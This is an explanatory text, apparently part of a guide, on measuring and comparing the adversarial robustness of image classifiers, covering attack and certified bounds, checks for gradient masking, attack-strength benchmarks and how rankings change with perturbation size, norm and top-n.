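| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
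|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified radius | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| True minimum distance | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Distance found by the attack | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 14 |

Counting the values up to each ε gives three curves:

| ε (in units of 1/255) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, from the attack | 10% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
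| True top-1 inaccuracy | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Upper bound, from the proof | 10% | 40% | 60% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

At 4/255, images 7, 8 and 9 are undecided. The attack missed an error on image 7, while images 8 and 9 are safe but the proof is too weak to show it. A tester who sees only the two bounds can't tell these cases apart.

To bound inaccuracy from both sides, the attack and the proof must use the same classifier, images, norm and n. For a smoothed classifier, the attack must change the ranking across many noisy copies of an image, and the tester needs fresh noise to check that it succeeded. Cohen and colleagues attacked one of their smoothed ImageNet classifiers this way and found errors for some images beyond their certified radii. Their main graphs also show an attack curve beside the certified ones, but it is for an undefended network of the same design, so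 the curves don't bound either model's inaccuracy from both sides.

Published gaps can be wide. For the colour-image network of Chiu and colleagues, the attack and the newer proof left 14.5% of images undecided, compared with 63% for the older proof.

Calling every uncertified image an error would therefore make a classifier's score depend on the choice of proof. At a patch area of 3%, *CostCert* certifies the top-5 label of 16.8% more images than the pairwise proof does. The older proof left those roughly 8,400 photographs uncertified, although no patch of that size could have caused an error on them. The difference is clearest for 2,365 photographs on which all 224 strips vote for the true label. A patch 96 pixels wide can control 114 votes, which leaves the true label with 110. The pairwise proof counts all 114 votes for each of the 999 rivals, so it can't rule out that the true label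 comes last. But two rivals would need 220 votes between them to tie with the true label, and only 114 are available, so the true label can't fall below second.

For example, Tjeng and colleagues used an exact program to resolve such undecided cases for an MNIST network. The attack and the best earlier proof had left 23.27% of the digits undecided. More than half of these, or 13.51% of all the digits, turned out to have no harmful perturbation.

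## Checking that the measured inaccuracy is not too low

A low measured inaccuracy can mean that the classifier is robust or that the attack is failing, and for most large networks no proof can show which. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues list checks that expose a failing attack. Each tests whether the results have a property they must have if the attack finds every error. Passing them all doesn't prove that a measurement is right, and they warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass every check.

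### Signs of a failing attack

If the raw inaccuracy curve falls as ε grows, the attack is missing errors at the larger size. Carrying errors forward corrects the curve but doesn't improve the attack. Common causes are steps that grow with ε and overshoot, or too few steps to search the larger region. The tester can start the attack at the larger size from the best perturbation found at the smaller one, and try several step sizes. If the attack is FGSM, the remedy is an iterative attack.

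An iterative attack can take the same step as FGSM and then improve on it, so it should never find fewer errors. Kurakin and colleagues' iterative attack on Inception v3 did find fewer than FGSM at the largest perturbation sizes, where its small steps were barely enough to reach the limit. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss for one image after every step. This loss, which the attack is meant to raise, should go up at almost every step. If it jumps up and down, smaller steps may help.

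A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a more serious sign. The white-box attacker has more information, so the black-box attack's extra errors show that the gradient is misleading the white-box attack. Averages can hide this, so the tester should compare the attacks image by image. Very few images should be misclassified only under the attack that doesn't use gradients. The tester should count those images, look for what they have in common, and then repair the white-box attack.

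Even random search can serve as the black-box attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying a few hundred thousand random perturbations on each of about a hundred images, starting far from the original image and moving closer whenever one causes an error. They also recommend an attack that uses only the classifier's predicted label. It needs many more queries, but a defence is less likely to block it by accident.

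*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) applied the black-box check to classifiers that compare inputs with stored examples, and to two small neural networks. It used SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the scores of slightly altered copies of the image. SPSA found fewer errors than PGD on every type of model except Laplace RFC, which the paper concludes was masking its gradients. The evidence for the other models is weaker, since SPSA used only 16 or 32 samples for each gradient estimate and may have found fewer errors because it was a poor attack.

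Doubling the attack's number of steps should barely change the measured inaccuracy. If the inaccuracy rises, the attack had not finished, and the tester should keep doubling until it levels off. At an ℓ∞ size of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks generally finish within 100 or 1,000 steps, according to Carlini and colleagues, but one published attack needed a million. Black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. The inaccuracy can level off and still be too low, because an attack with a gradient of zero doesn't move however many steps it takes.

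The last sign that the measured inaccuracy is too low is a curve that never approaches 100%. With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker could replace the picture with one from another class, so a top-1 attack that still fails is faulty. The tester should extend the curve until it reaches 100%, even if that requires perturbations too large to be informative about the classifier.

### Gradient masking

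The usual cause of these signs is gradient masking, in which the gradient near an image doesn't point towards the perturbations that cause errors, so an attack that follows the gradient doesn't find them.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the network. A pixel at 0.52 becomes 0.5, and so does a pixel at 0.521. Tiny changes have no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't start. But a change of 0.04 takes the pixel from 0.52 to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6, so the network's input changes by 0.1, more than twice the attacker's change. The rounding may have made the classifier easier to fool, even though the low inaccuracy measured with PGD makes it look secure.

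The repair depends on what is hiding the errors:

| Cause | What to do |
|---|---|
| Scores so far apart that the gradient of the loss rounds to zero | Use a margin or DLR loss |
| A processing step without a useful gradient, such as rounding | Keep the real step in the forward pass, and replace it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass |
| Random changes to the image or the network | Fix the randomness and confirm that the attack works, then restore it and average the gradient over many random draws |
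| Training against one particular attack | Test with a different attack, from several random starting points |
| Unknown | Make perturbations on a similar undefended network and try them on the defended one |

A simple approximation for the rounding defence is to ignore the rounding in the backward pass, because the rounded image is close to the original.

Masking can also appear when nobody has added anything unusual to the network. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) studied TRADES, a common method of training classifiers to resist attack. In some training runs, the loss became jagged around the images, and ten-step PGD then overestimated the classifier's robustness. The measured accuracy under PGD changed only slightly when this happened, so a tester who watched only the accuracy could easily have missed the problem. Two statistics calculated from the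 gradients, one of which measured how well the attack had converged, changed sharply in the same pass through the training data.

### The grey-image floor

Carlini and colleagues point out that no classifier can do better than random guessing against an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 on a 0–1 pixel scale. Every pixel value lies within 0.5 of mid-grey, so the attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey picture.

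The argument extends to any n. The classifier gives the grey picture a single ranking, and only n labels fit in its top n. Every example whose true label is one of the other C − n labels therefore counts as an error. On a balanced validation set, where all C classes have the same number of examples, those labels account for a share 1 − n/C of the examples. Inaccuracy can't fall as ε grows, so at every ℓ∞ size from 0.5 upwards

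Iₙ(ε) ≥ 1 − n/C

| Data set | Floor for n = 1 | Floor for n = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 90% | 50% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 99.9% | 99.5% |

If the classes differ in size, the combined share of the n largest classes replaces n/C. If pixel values must be whole numbers from 0 to 255, the floor applies from a perturbation size of 128/255, because no whole number is exactly halfway between 0 and 255. The floor also holds for other norms at larger sizes, such as an ℓ2 size of 0.5√d, which is 27.7 for a CIFAR-10 image.

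A measured curve below the floor proves that the attack has missed errors. Adding the grey picture to the results would raise the curve to the floor, but the results would still lack the errors missed at smaller sizes, which matter more. A working attack usually pushes inaccuracy past the floor long before ε reaches 0.5. For example, the inaccuracy of the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Risse and colleagues tested had already reached 100% at ε = 8/255.

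Distances between real images also limit how robust a classifier can plausibly be. Carlini and colleagues note that the median ℓ2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar digit with a different label is less than 9, so a claim that the median digit can withstand larger perturbations is not credible.

### When a top-n curve need not reach 100%

At an ℓ∞ size of 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other. If a classifier predicts at least two different labels across all images, then for any correct label the attacker can choose an image that the classifier labels differently. The true top-1 curve must therefore reach 100% by ε = 1.

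For larger n, a label might stay in the top n on every possible image, as "medium" did for n = 2 in the earlier example of a classifier that sorts inputs by a single number. The true curve then levels off below 100%.

To tell a real plateau from a failing attack, the tester can look, for each class, for any valid image on which the classifier ranks that class below n-th place. Photographs from other classes, the grey picture and random noise are good candidates. One such image proves that every example of the class must become an error by ε = 1. The image's distance from any example of the class is also an upper limit on that example's top-n minimum distance.

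On ImageNet, the top five for any image excludes 995 of the 1,000 labels, so this search should succeed easily for n = 5, and the curve should reach 100%. With ten classes and n = 9, the search succeeds only if it finds an image on which the label comes last, so it may fail. A failed search doesn't prove that the plateau is real. The tester should also confirm that the attack used a top-n loss, since the curve from a top-1 attack can level off much too early. Even a real plateau can't be below 1 − n/C once ε reaches 0.5.

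### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a defence that shows how much a standard attack can miss. Its classifier receives each picture at four resolutions, with random noise, small shifts and changes of contrast and colour. Several layers of the network each make a prediction, and a rule called CrossMax combines them. CrossMax adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then gives each class a middling score from among the layers, such as the third highest, so an attacker gains little by completely fooling one layer.

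Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 (inaccuracies of about 28% and 52%), measured with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ size of 8/255. Adding some training on attacked images lowered the inaccuracies to about 22% and 49%, better than the best published results at the time. The perturbations that fooled the model also tended to look like the class it mistook them for. They expected a model with this property to be robust.

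Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues tested the claim in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024). The first version of their report contained the bug Fort discovered, which allowed perturbations far above 8/255. The table gives inaccuracies from the corrected version, measured on 100 test images and averaged over ten runs. Each row from "With CrossMax removed" to "With more steps" adds a change to the PGD attack in the row above.

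| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | 35.9% |
| AutoAttack | 38.2% | 52.1% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 46.0% | 65.4% |
| With CrossMax removed while making the perturbation | 67.4% | 77.8% |
| With gradients averaged over the randomness | 72.5% | 80.5% |
| With more steps, more averaging and a margin-type loss | 88.7% | 86.2% |
| Best of the PGD and adapted Auto-PGD attacks | 89.1% | 86.4% |

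Plain PGD beat AutoAttack, probably because its many steps reduced the effect of the randomness. The largest gain on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a simple average, making perturbations against that version, and then using them on the real defence. These worked, so CrossMax had been hiding errors instead of removing them. Zhang and colleagues also plotted the loss around an image and found sharp spikes everywhere. Most disappeared when they held the random choices constant.

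On CIFAR-10, the adapted attacks raised the measured inaccuracy by 51 points over AutoAttack. The final figure comes from only 100 images, but its margin of error is about ±6 points, far too small to explain the gap. The 51-point increase doesn't apply directly to the 28% inaccuracy in the original paper, which came from a larger model that was not public. The re-evaluated models were trained with the released code, and their inaccuracy under AutoAttack was already 38.2%.

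Fort replied to the first version in January 2025, before the corrected figures appeared. He accepted that the defence was somewhat vulnerable but argued that its robustness was still significant, citing his preliminary figure of under 80% inaccuracy for a stronger CIFAR-100 model. He also argued that an attack that changes what people see shouldn't automatically count as the model's failure. Zhang and colleagues agree that some of their perturbations resemble the new class, such as one that turns a cat into a dog, but found that others don't. Some of the errors may therefore not be the model's failures, but the large gap between AutoAttack and the adapted attacks is still strong evidence of masking.

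### Checks added since 2019

The re-evaluation used a test that Roland Zimmermann and colleagues proposed in 2022. The tester replaces the network's last layer and trains the new one so that every image has a nearby perturbed version with a different label. An attack that fails to find such a version is too weak. The original evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere" passed only 60% of these tests. The test can also expose a weakness that two attacks share, which comparing their results can't do.

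Zhang and colleagues also guarded against bugs that make the inaccuracy too high. One program saves the perturbed images to disk, and a separate program loads them and tests them against the original images and the complete defence. This prevents a mistake in how the attack tracks its limit from affecting the final count.

Adapting an attack to a particular defence is the most demanding part of the work. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing defences, only one re-evaluated them, so many defences may never face an adapted attack. AI agents could do some of this work. On *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark presented in 2025, the strongest group of agents broke 87% of defences written as exercises but only 37% of real ones. A failed attempt by those agents was therefore weak evidence that a defence worked, although newer models may do better.

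### Estimating the remaining shortfall

An attack can pass every check and still miss errors. The tester can estimate how many by comparing its results with the pooled results of many other attacks. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022), Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues recombined parts of known attacks to make 576 attacks. They ranked each one by the area between its accuracy curve and the curve of the best results from all 576. The ranking depended heavily on the data, the model and the threat model, so no single attack can serve as the standard for all the others.

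Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, made a similar comparison of 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For every image, AttackBench keeps the smallest successful perturbation from any attack, which gives a pooled curve. It then measures the area under each attack's robust-accuracy curve. If Iₐ(ε) is the top-1 inaccuracy that attack a measures, the area is

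Aₐ = ∫₀^ε₀ (1 − Iₐ(ε)) dε

where ε₀ is the smallest size at which the pooled inaccuracy reaches 100%. The area equals the average of the distances found by the attack, with any distance above ε₀ counted as ε₀. A stronger attack has a smaller area.

The attack optimality index compares this area with the pooled one, A_pool:

Optimality = (ρ₀ε₀ − Aₐ) / (ρ₀ε₀ − A_pool)

Here ρ₀ is the clean accuracy, so ρ₀ε₀ is the area an attack would have if it found no errors beyond those on clean inputs. The index is the share of the pool's reduction in area that the attack achieves alone. It is 1 if the attack matches the pool at every size and 0 if it adds no errors below ε₀.

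Take the ten-image example again, and suppose that the pool finds every true minimum distance while one attack misses some, in units of 1/255:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| One attack | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 14 |

The pool reaches 100% at 12, so ε₀ is 12 and the attack's distance of 14 counts as 12. The areas are 3.9 for the pool and 4.3 for the attack. With a clean accuracy of 0.9, ρ₀ε₀ is 10.8, and the optimality is (10.8 − 4.3)/(10.8 − 3.9), or 94%. But at 4/255 the attack finds six errors and the pool finds seven, so the attack's inaccuracy is ten percentage points too low. A tester should report the gap in inaccuracy at each ε as well as the optimality.

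The same formulas work for larger n, using top-n inaccuracy and top-n clean accuracy. If the pooled top-n curve levels off below 100%, the tester has to choose ε₀.

No attack in AttackBench averaged 100% across the models. For ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the best was a targeted version of Auto-PGD, at 97.6%. One implementation of another attack succeeded on only about 43% of CIFAR-10 images, even with no limit on the perturbation's ℓ∞ size. The 100% check would have exposed this problem.

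Two implementations of the same attack can also give very different results. Under an ℓ1 norm on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD code had an optimality of 90.9%, while the version in the ART library had 26%. The ART version made five random starts by default instead of one, and used up its passes before it could try smaller perturbations. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) recommends auditing an attack's code before relying on its results. A simple first check is to run the attack on an undefended model with known results.

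Scionis and colleagues used the index in 2026 to compare their minimum-norm ensembles with AutoAttack. The table gives the average optimality on the 13 models they did not use to design the ensembles. The brackets give the number of those models on which the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack.

| Norm | AutoAttack | 4,000 passes | 8,000 passes | 12,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 97.8% (8) | 98.6% (12) | 98.9% (13) |
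| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 98.8% (12) | 99.4% (12) | 99.6% (12) |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% (9) | 99.5% (10) | 99.6% (10) |

Extra passes helped most under ℓ1. Tripling them for ℓ∞ added only 0.3 points. AutoAttack was slightly stronger at the usual ℓ∞ perturbation sizes, but the ensemble did better over the whole curve on 10 of the 13 models. The comparison somewhat favours the ensembles, because Scionis and colleagues drew them from the same pool that defines 100%. They also estimated AutoAttack's curve by joining its results at separate sizes with straight lines.

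An optimality near 100% means only that an attack performs almost as well as the pool. The pooled inaccuracy is a lower bound on the true inaccuracy, and a new attack that finds smaller perturbations would lower the optimality of every older attack. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their gradient-based pool can't reliably test models that mask gradients, since all its attacks could miss the same errors and still score well. If a model shows any sign of masking, the pool also needs black-box attacks and at least one attack adapted to the defence.

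## Why two curves may not show which model is more vulnerable

Suppose a tester has measured two models' inaccuracy curves so well that stronger attacks would barely change them. If one model's curve is lower at every perturbation size, that model is less vulnerable for the chosen norm and n. Often neither curve is lower at every size, and which model is less vulnerable then depends on the size, norm or n the tester picks.

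### Curves that cross

Risse and colleagues give an example of two classifiers that both label every clean point in a small data set correctly. Half of the points lie within ε of the first classifier's boundary, and the rest lie more than 2ε away. Every point lies between ε and 2ε from the second classifier's boundary. At perturbation size ε, the inaccuracies are 50% for the first classifier and 0% for the second. At 2ε, they are 50% and 100%. Accurate results at a single size could therefore be used to promote either classifier.

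The same thing happens with trained networks. These are the top-1 inaccuracies that Risse and colleagues measured for five small CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞ attacks:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial training (on attacked images) | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| KW (for provable robustness) | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| MMR + AT (wide margins plus adversarial training) | 42% | 63% | 84% |
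| MMR-UNIV (wide margins in ℓ1 and ℓ∞) | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training has the lowest inaccuracy at 1/255, but only the third lowest at 4/255, where KW has the lowest. At 8/255 it has the highest inaccuracy of the four robust methods, one point above MMR-UNIV and 19 points above KW. The one-point gap is too small to matter much, but the reversal with KW is large, and papers use all three sizes for CIFAR-10.

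Risse and colleagues also prove that the ranking of two classifiers by inaccuracy can reverse any number of times as the perturbation size increases. For any two finite lists of perturbation sizes with no size in common, one can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier has the lower inaccuracy at every size on the first list, and the other at every size on the second.

Their construction uses inputs that are single numbers. Suppose we want classifier A to be ahead at sizes 1 and 3, and classifier B at sizes 2 and 4. A answers "high" for numbers from 4 upwards and "low" otherwise, while B has its cutoff at −4. The data are four "high" inputs, at 5.5, 5.5, 7.5 and 7.5, and three "low" inputs, at −4.5, −6.5 and −6.5. Both classifiers get all seven right when they are clean. An input becomes an error once ε reaches its distance from the cutoff:

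| ε | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's errors | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B's errors | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The "high" inputs are close to A's cutoff but far from B's, and the "low" inputs are the other way round. We can therefore shape each curve without affecting the other, and we only need to add inputs to cover more perturbation sizes.

The curves of trained networks may never cross this often, but the proof shows that a model's lead at a few sizes doesn't rule out a crossing between them. Sometimes the tester can rule one out because inaccuracy never falls as ε grows. In the CIFAR-10 table, KW's inaccuracy at 8/255 (73%) is below MMR-UNIV's at 4/255 (74%), so KW must have the lower inaccuracy at every size from 4/255 to 8/255. The table doesn't rule out a crossing between 1/255 and 4/255, because KW's inaccuracy at 4/255 (57%) is above MMR-UNIV's at 1/255 (54%). A minimum-norm attack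 avoids the problem by measuring the whole curve.

Some curves cross at perturbation sizes too large to matter. Dong and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained on PGD attacks and the other by TRADES. On clean images, the TRADES network has the higher inaccuracy, 15.1% against 12.7%. At 8/255, under an iterative version of FGSM, it has the lower inaccuracy, 43.2% against 51.7%. Its inaccuracy is still lower at 0.05 (about 13/255) but higher again at 0.15, so the curves cross at least twice. However, 0.15 is more than half the smallest ℓ∞ distance between differently labelled CIFAR-10 images, so the order at that size is probably weak evidence of which network is better.

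The broadest current evidence comes from a July 2026 study by Scionis and colleagues, who used AutoAttack to rank 20 robust CIFAR-10 models and ten robust ImageNet models at ten perturbation sizes. Under ℓ2, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking across those sizes. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places.

Ranks can exaggerate small differences. At the customary ℓ2 size of 0.5, five of the CIFAR-10 models have inaccuracies between 34.2% and 35.8%, so a difference of 16 images in 1,000 can change a model's rank by four places. Other crossings reverse large differences. At the same size, a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks has an inaccuracy of 28.9%, compared with 41.1% for one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, but at larger sizes the second network has the lower inaccuracy.

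Scionis and colleagues also report seeing only one pair of models whose curves cross beyond the customary size under ℓ∞. These two ImageNet models have inaccuracies of 46.1% and 54.8% at 4/255, and their order reverses at larger sizes. A single pair is compatible with all ten models changing rank, because the ten sizes cover the whole curve, so crossings below 4/255 also change the ranking. For example, a model with few errors on clean inputs may soon make more errors than another model as the perturbation grows.

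There may be more late crossings than that, however. One CIFAR-10 network ranks third at 8/255 but first when the study scores each ℓ∞ curve by its area. At some other sizes, it must therefore have a lower inaccuracy than each of the two networks that rank above it at 8/255. Unless it has a large lead at small sizes, its inaccuracy becomes lower than theirs beyond 8/255.

### Different starting points

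A model that makes many errors on clean images has fewer correct answers that an attack can change. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) therefore distinguish two curves. The robustness curve is the inaccuracy curve, which starts at the clean inaccuracy. The margin curve shows how many images have a predicted label that an attacker can change, whether or not that label was right, and it always starts at zero.

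A simpler way to remove the starting point is to subtract the clean inaccuracy from the whole curve. Suppose two models give these results:

| | ε = 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, inaccuracy | 5% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Model B, inaccuracy | 20% | 32% | 45% | 70% |
| Model A, increase from the start | 0 | 25 points | 55 points | 85 points |
| Model B, increase from the start | 0 | 12 points | 25 points | 50 points |

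At 2/255, A makes fewer errors than B, although the attack has added about twice as many errors to A as to B. By 4/255, B is better on both measures.

The increase in inaccuracy isn't enough to rank classifiers. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 picture a frog has an inaccuracy of 90% at every perturbation size, so its increase is always zero. The inaccuracy itself matters more to someone who has to use the model, because it includes all the wrong answers. The increase is useful for judging how much harm the attack does.

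Which model is better to use also depends on how often attacks happen. If attackers perturb a share a of the images, chosen at random, the expected inaccuracy is

(1 − a) · I₁(0) + a · I₁(ε)

For attacks at 4/255, this gives 5 + 55a percent for model A and 20 + 25a percent for model B. The two are equal when a is 0.5, so A makes fewer errors overall unless attackers perturb more than half of the images. For attacks at 2/255, A makes fewer errors however common the attacks are. Real attackers may concentrate on particular images, so the formula is only a rough guide.

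The curves of an ordinary network and a robust one usually cross at a very small perturbation size. In tests by Dong and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a clean inaccuracy of 7.4%, compared with 12.7% for the network trained on PGD attacks. The ordinary network's median ℓ∞ distance was 0.002, which means half of its answers were wrong at that perturbation size. The robust network's median was 0.030. Their curves must therefore have crossed before 0.002, which is about half of one brightness step.

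Clean accuracy is a common price of robust training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculated this cost for 186 robust models from the four RobustBench rankings. The last three columns give the average increase in clean inaccuracy, in percentage points, over different ordinary models:

| Ranking | Models | Mean clean inaccuracy | Over the best ordinary model | Over the same or a similar design | Over exactly the same design |
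|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 8.2% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 33.4% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 26.9% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The comparison with the best ordinary model overstates how much accuracy is lost through robust training, because that model may have a better design or more training data. Comparisons with ordinary models of the same design are more informative, but Bunzel found exact matches for only 90 models and used a related design for another 94. The figures for ordinary models also come from published papers and software libraries, so training recipes may differ. The newest robust model dates from 2024. Even so, the loss is clear in all four rankings. The ten most robust models in each ranking score an average of 5.7 to 21.2 points below the best ordinary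 model.

Robust models also differ greatly from one another in clean inaccuracy. In the ℓ∞ ranking for CIFAR-10, it ranges from 4.8% to 55.3%, so the curves of two models can start 50 points apart.

### Different norms

Changing the norm can reverse a ranking even when the images and models stay the same. The next table gives inaccuracies that Scionis and colleagues measured with AutoAttack for four CIFAR-10 networks, at one perturbation size for each norm. The first two networks have the same design and come from the same research team.

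| Network trained against | ℓ1, size 12 | ℓ2, size 0.5 | ℓ∞, size 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attacks | 94.7% | 34.3% | 42.4% |
| ℓ2 attacks | 56.9% | 22.9% | 55.9% |
| ℓ1 attacks | 48.0% | 37.8% | 64.5% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks | 58.7% | 41.1% | 64.5% |

Each network trained against a single norm has the lowest inaccuracy of the four under that norm. The network trained against all three norms is not the best under any of them, although differences in design may explain part of the gap. One network trained against ℓ0 attacks ranks first of 20 over the whole ℓ0 curve, yet its inaccuracy is 100% at the ℓ∞ size of 8/255.

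A two-pixel example shows how the choice of norm can reverse which classifier is more vulnerable. Suppose classifier A decides by the sign of x₁ and classifier B by the sign of x₁ + x₂. For the input (1, 0.6), an attacker must lower x₁ by 1 to fool A, so the distance is 1 under every norm from ℓ1 to ℓ∞. To fool B, the attacker must lower the sum by 1.6. Lowering both numbers by 0.8 is the smallest way to do this under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1. This perturbation has a size of 0.8 under ℓ∞, which counts only the largest change, about 1.13 under ℓ2, and 1.6 under ℓ1. A is therefore harder to fool than B under ℓ∞ but easier to fool under ℓ2 and ℓ1.

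For two-class linear classifiers, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the whole curve. The amount differs between classifiers, so Risse and colleagues could construct two whose curves cross under ℓ2 but not under ℓ∞. If the decision boundary is curved, changing the norm can also change the curve's shape. Göpfert and colleagues placed points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabolic decision boundary. The ℓ2 curve jumps from 0% to 100% at a perturbation size of 1, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves rise in steps.

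Measuring robustness only under ℓ∞ can therefore be misleading. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models and found that robust accuracy was 12.3 points lower than under ℓ∞ when averaged over several norms, and 23.5 points lower in the worst case across the norms. ℓ1 attacks consistently did the most damage to models trained against ℓ∞. The size of these drops depends on the perturbation limit chosen for each norm, and a tighter ℓ1 limit would shrink them.

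A model that does well under one norm can also do well under others. Three of the ten ImageNet models that Scionis and colleagues tested rank in the top four under ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, although their training used only ℓ∞ attacks. A tester can't assume this will happen, but a lead under every relevant norm is much stronger evidence of robustness than a lead under one.

### Different values of n

A model can be less vulnerable for n = 1 and more vulnerable for n = 5 at the same perturbation size. Suppose two models have these minimum distances for the same five images, in units of 1/255:

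| Image | A, top-1 | A, top-5 | B, top-1 | B, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 14 |

At 4/255, A's top-1 inaccuracy is 40% and B's is 80%. A's top-5 inaccuracy is also 40%, but B's is only 20%.

The difference comes from how many rival labels are close to the true one. For model A, the nearest rival is usually fairly far away, but the next four are only slightly farther, so a perturbation that reaches the first needs to be only a little larger to reach them all. For model B, most images have one very close rival and few others nearby. The model might barely distinguish a laptop from a notebook but separate both clearly from everything else. A small perturbation can then push the true label into second place, but pushing it into sixth takes a much larger one. Pushing it into sixth would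 also be harder if the rivals lay in conflicting directions.

No published study appears to have tested for such reversals across many models, using attacks designed for each n. Existing results are only suggestive. In the FGSM tests by Sen and colleagues, AlexNet and RegNetY swap places between n = 1 and n = 5 at ε = 0.03, but their top-1 results differ by only about three images in 5,000.

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), seven ImageNet networks ranked in the same order by top-1 and top-5 inaccuracy at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 16/256. This was true both under a one-step attack on each network and under the worst of a set of attacks transferred from other networks. None of these attacks was designed for n = 5, so the comparison could have missed a reversal in the order.

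The closest published case, *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2023), shows that the choice of n can change which model does best on altered photographs. The researchers disguised ImageNet photographs with overlays, colour patterns and other visible changes, then had models sort them into 16 broad classes. Among the best models from five families, a vision transformer called ViT-B8 did best for n = 1, while a version of CLIP, which matches images to text, did best for n = 3 and n = 5. The disguises were not limited by a norm or fitted to each model, so these results don't measure worst-case inaccuracy at a given ε.

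The term "top-k robustness" can also cause confusion. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) defines it to mean that no permitted perturbation changes which labels are in the top k. A classifier can have this property for k = 1 but not for k = 2, because the second and third labels may swap while the first stays the same. With top-n inaccuracy, however, an image that is safe for n = 1 is always safe for n = 2, so results for the two properties can't be ranked together.

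### When one model is clearly less vulnerable

A comparison is safe when both curves use the same images, norm, n and attack effort, and one lies below the other at every perturbation size that matters. The gap must also be larger than the margin of error for two models tested on the same images. The range of sizes should run from the smallest perturbation of interest to the size at which people stop recognising the original class, so a crossing beyond that point doesn't undermine the comparison.

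A stronger attack can by itself reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* compared an Inception v3 network trained on one-step attacks with an ordinary Inception ResNet v2. Under a one-step attack, top-1 inaccuracy was 26.6% for the Inception v3 network and 50.7% for the Inception ResNet v2. Adding a small random step before the attack raised these figures to 64.8% and 56.3%, making the Inception v3 network the more vulnerable of the two.

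Giving both models the same number of attack steps doesn't guarantee a fair test either. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 pretrained image networks at an ℓ2 size of 0.25, first with 10 steps of PGD and then with 200. For images that each network had initially classified correctly, they measured how often the true label still scored higher than the class that ranked second before the attack. For one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, this share fell from 60.1% with 10 steps to 8.4% with 200. For another, DINO ViT-S/16, it fell by only 2.0 percentage points.

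Seventeen of the 42 networks lost at least 20 points. The 10-step result did not help predict which ones, since its rank correlation with the later loss was −0.006. A better predictor was how much further the 10-step attack reduced the true label's lead than a single step did, relative to the reduction predicted from the gradient. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later loss, and Huang and colleagues suggest using it to choose which models need the longer attack.

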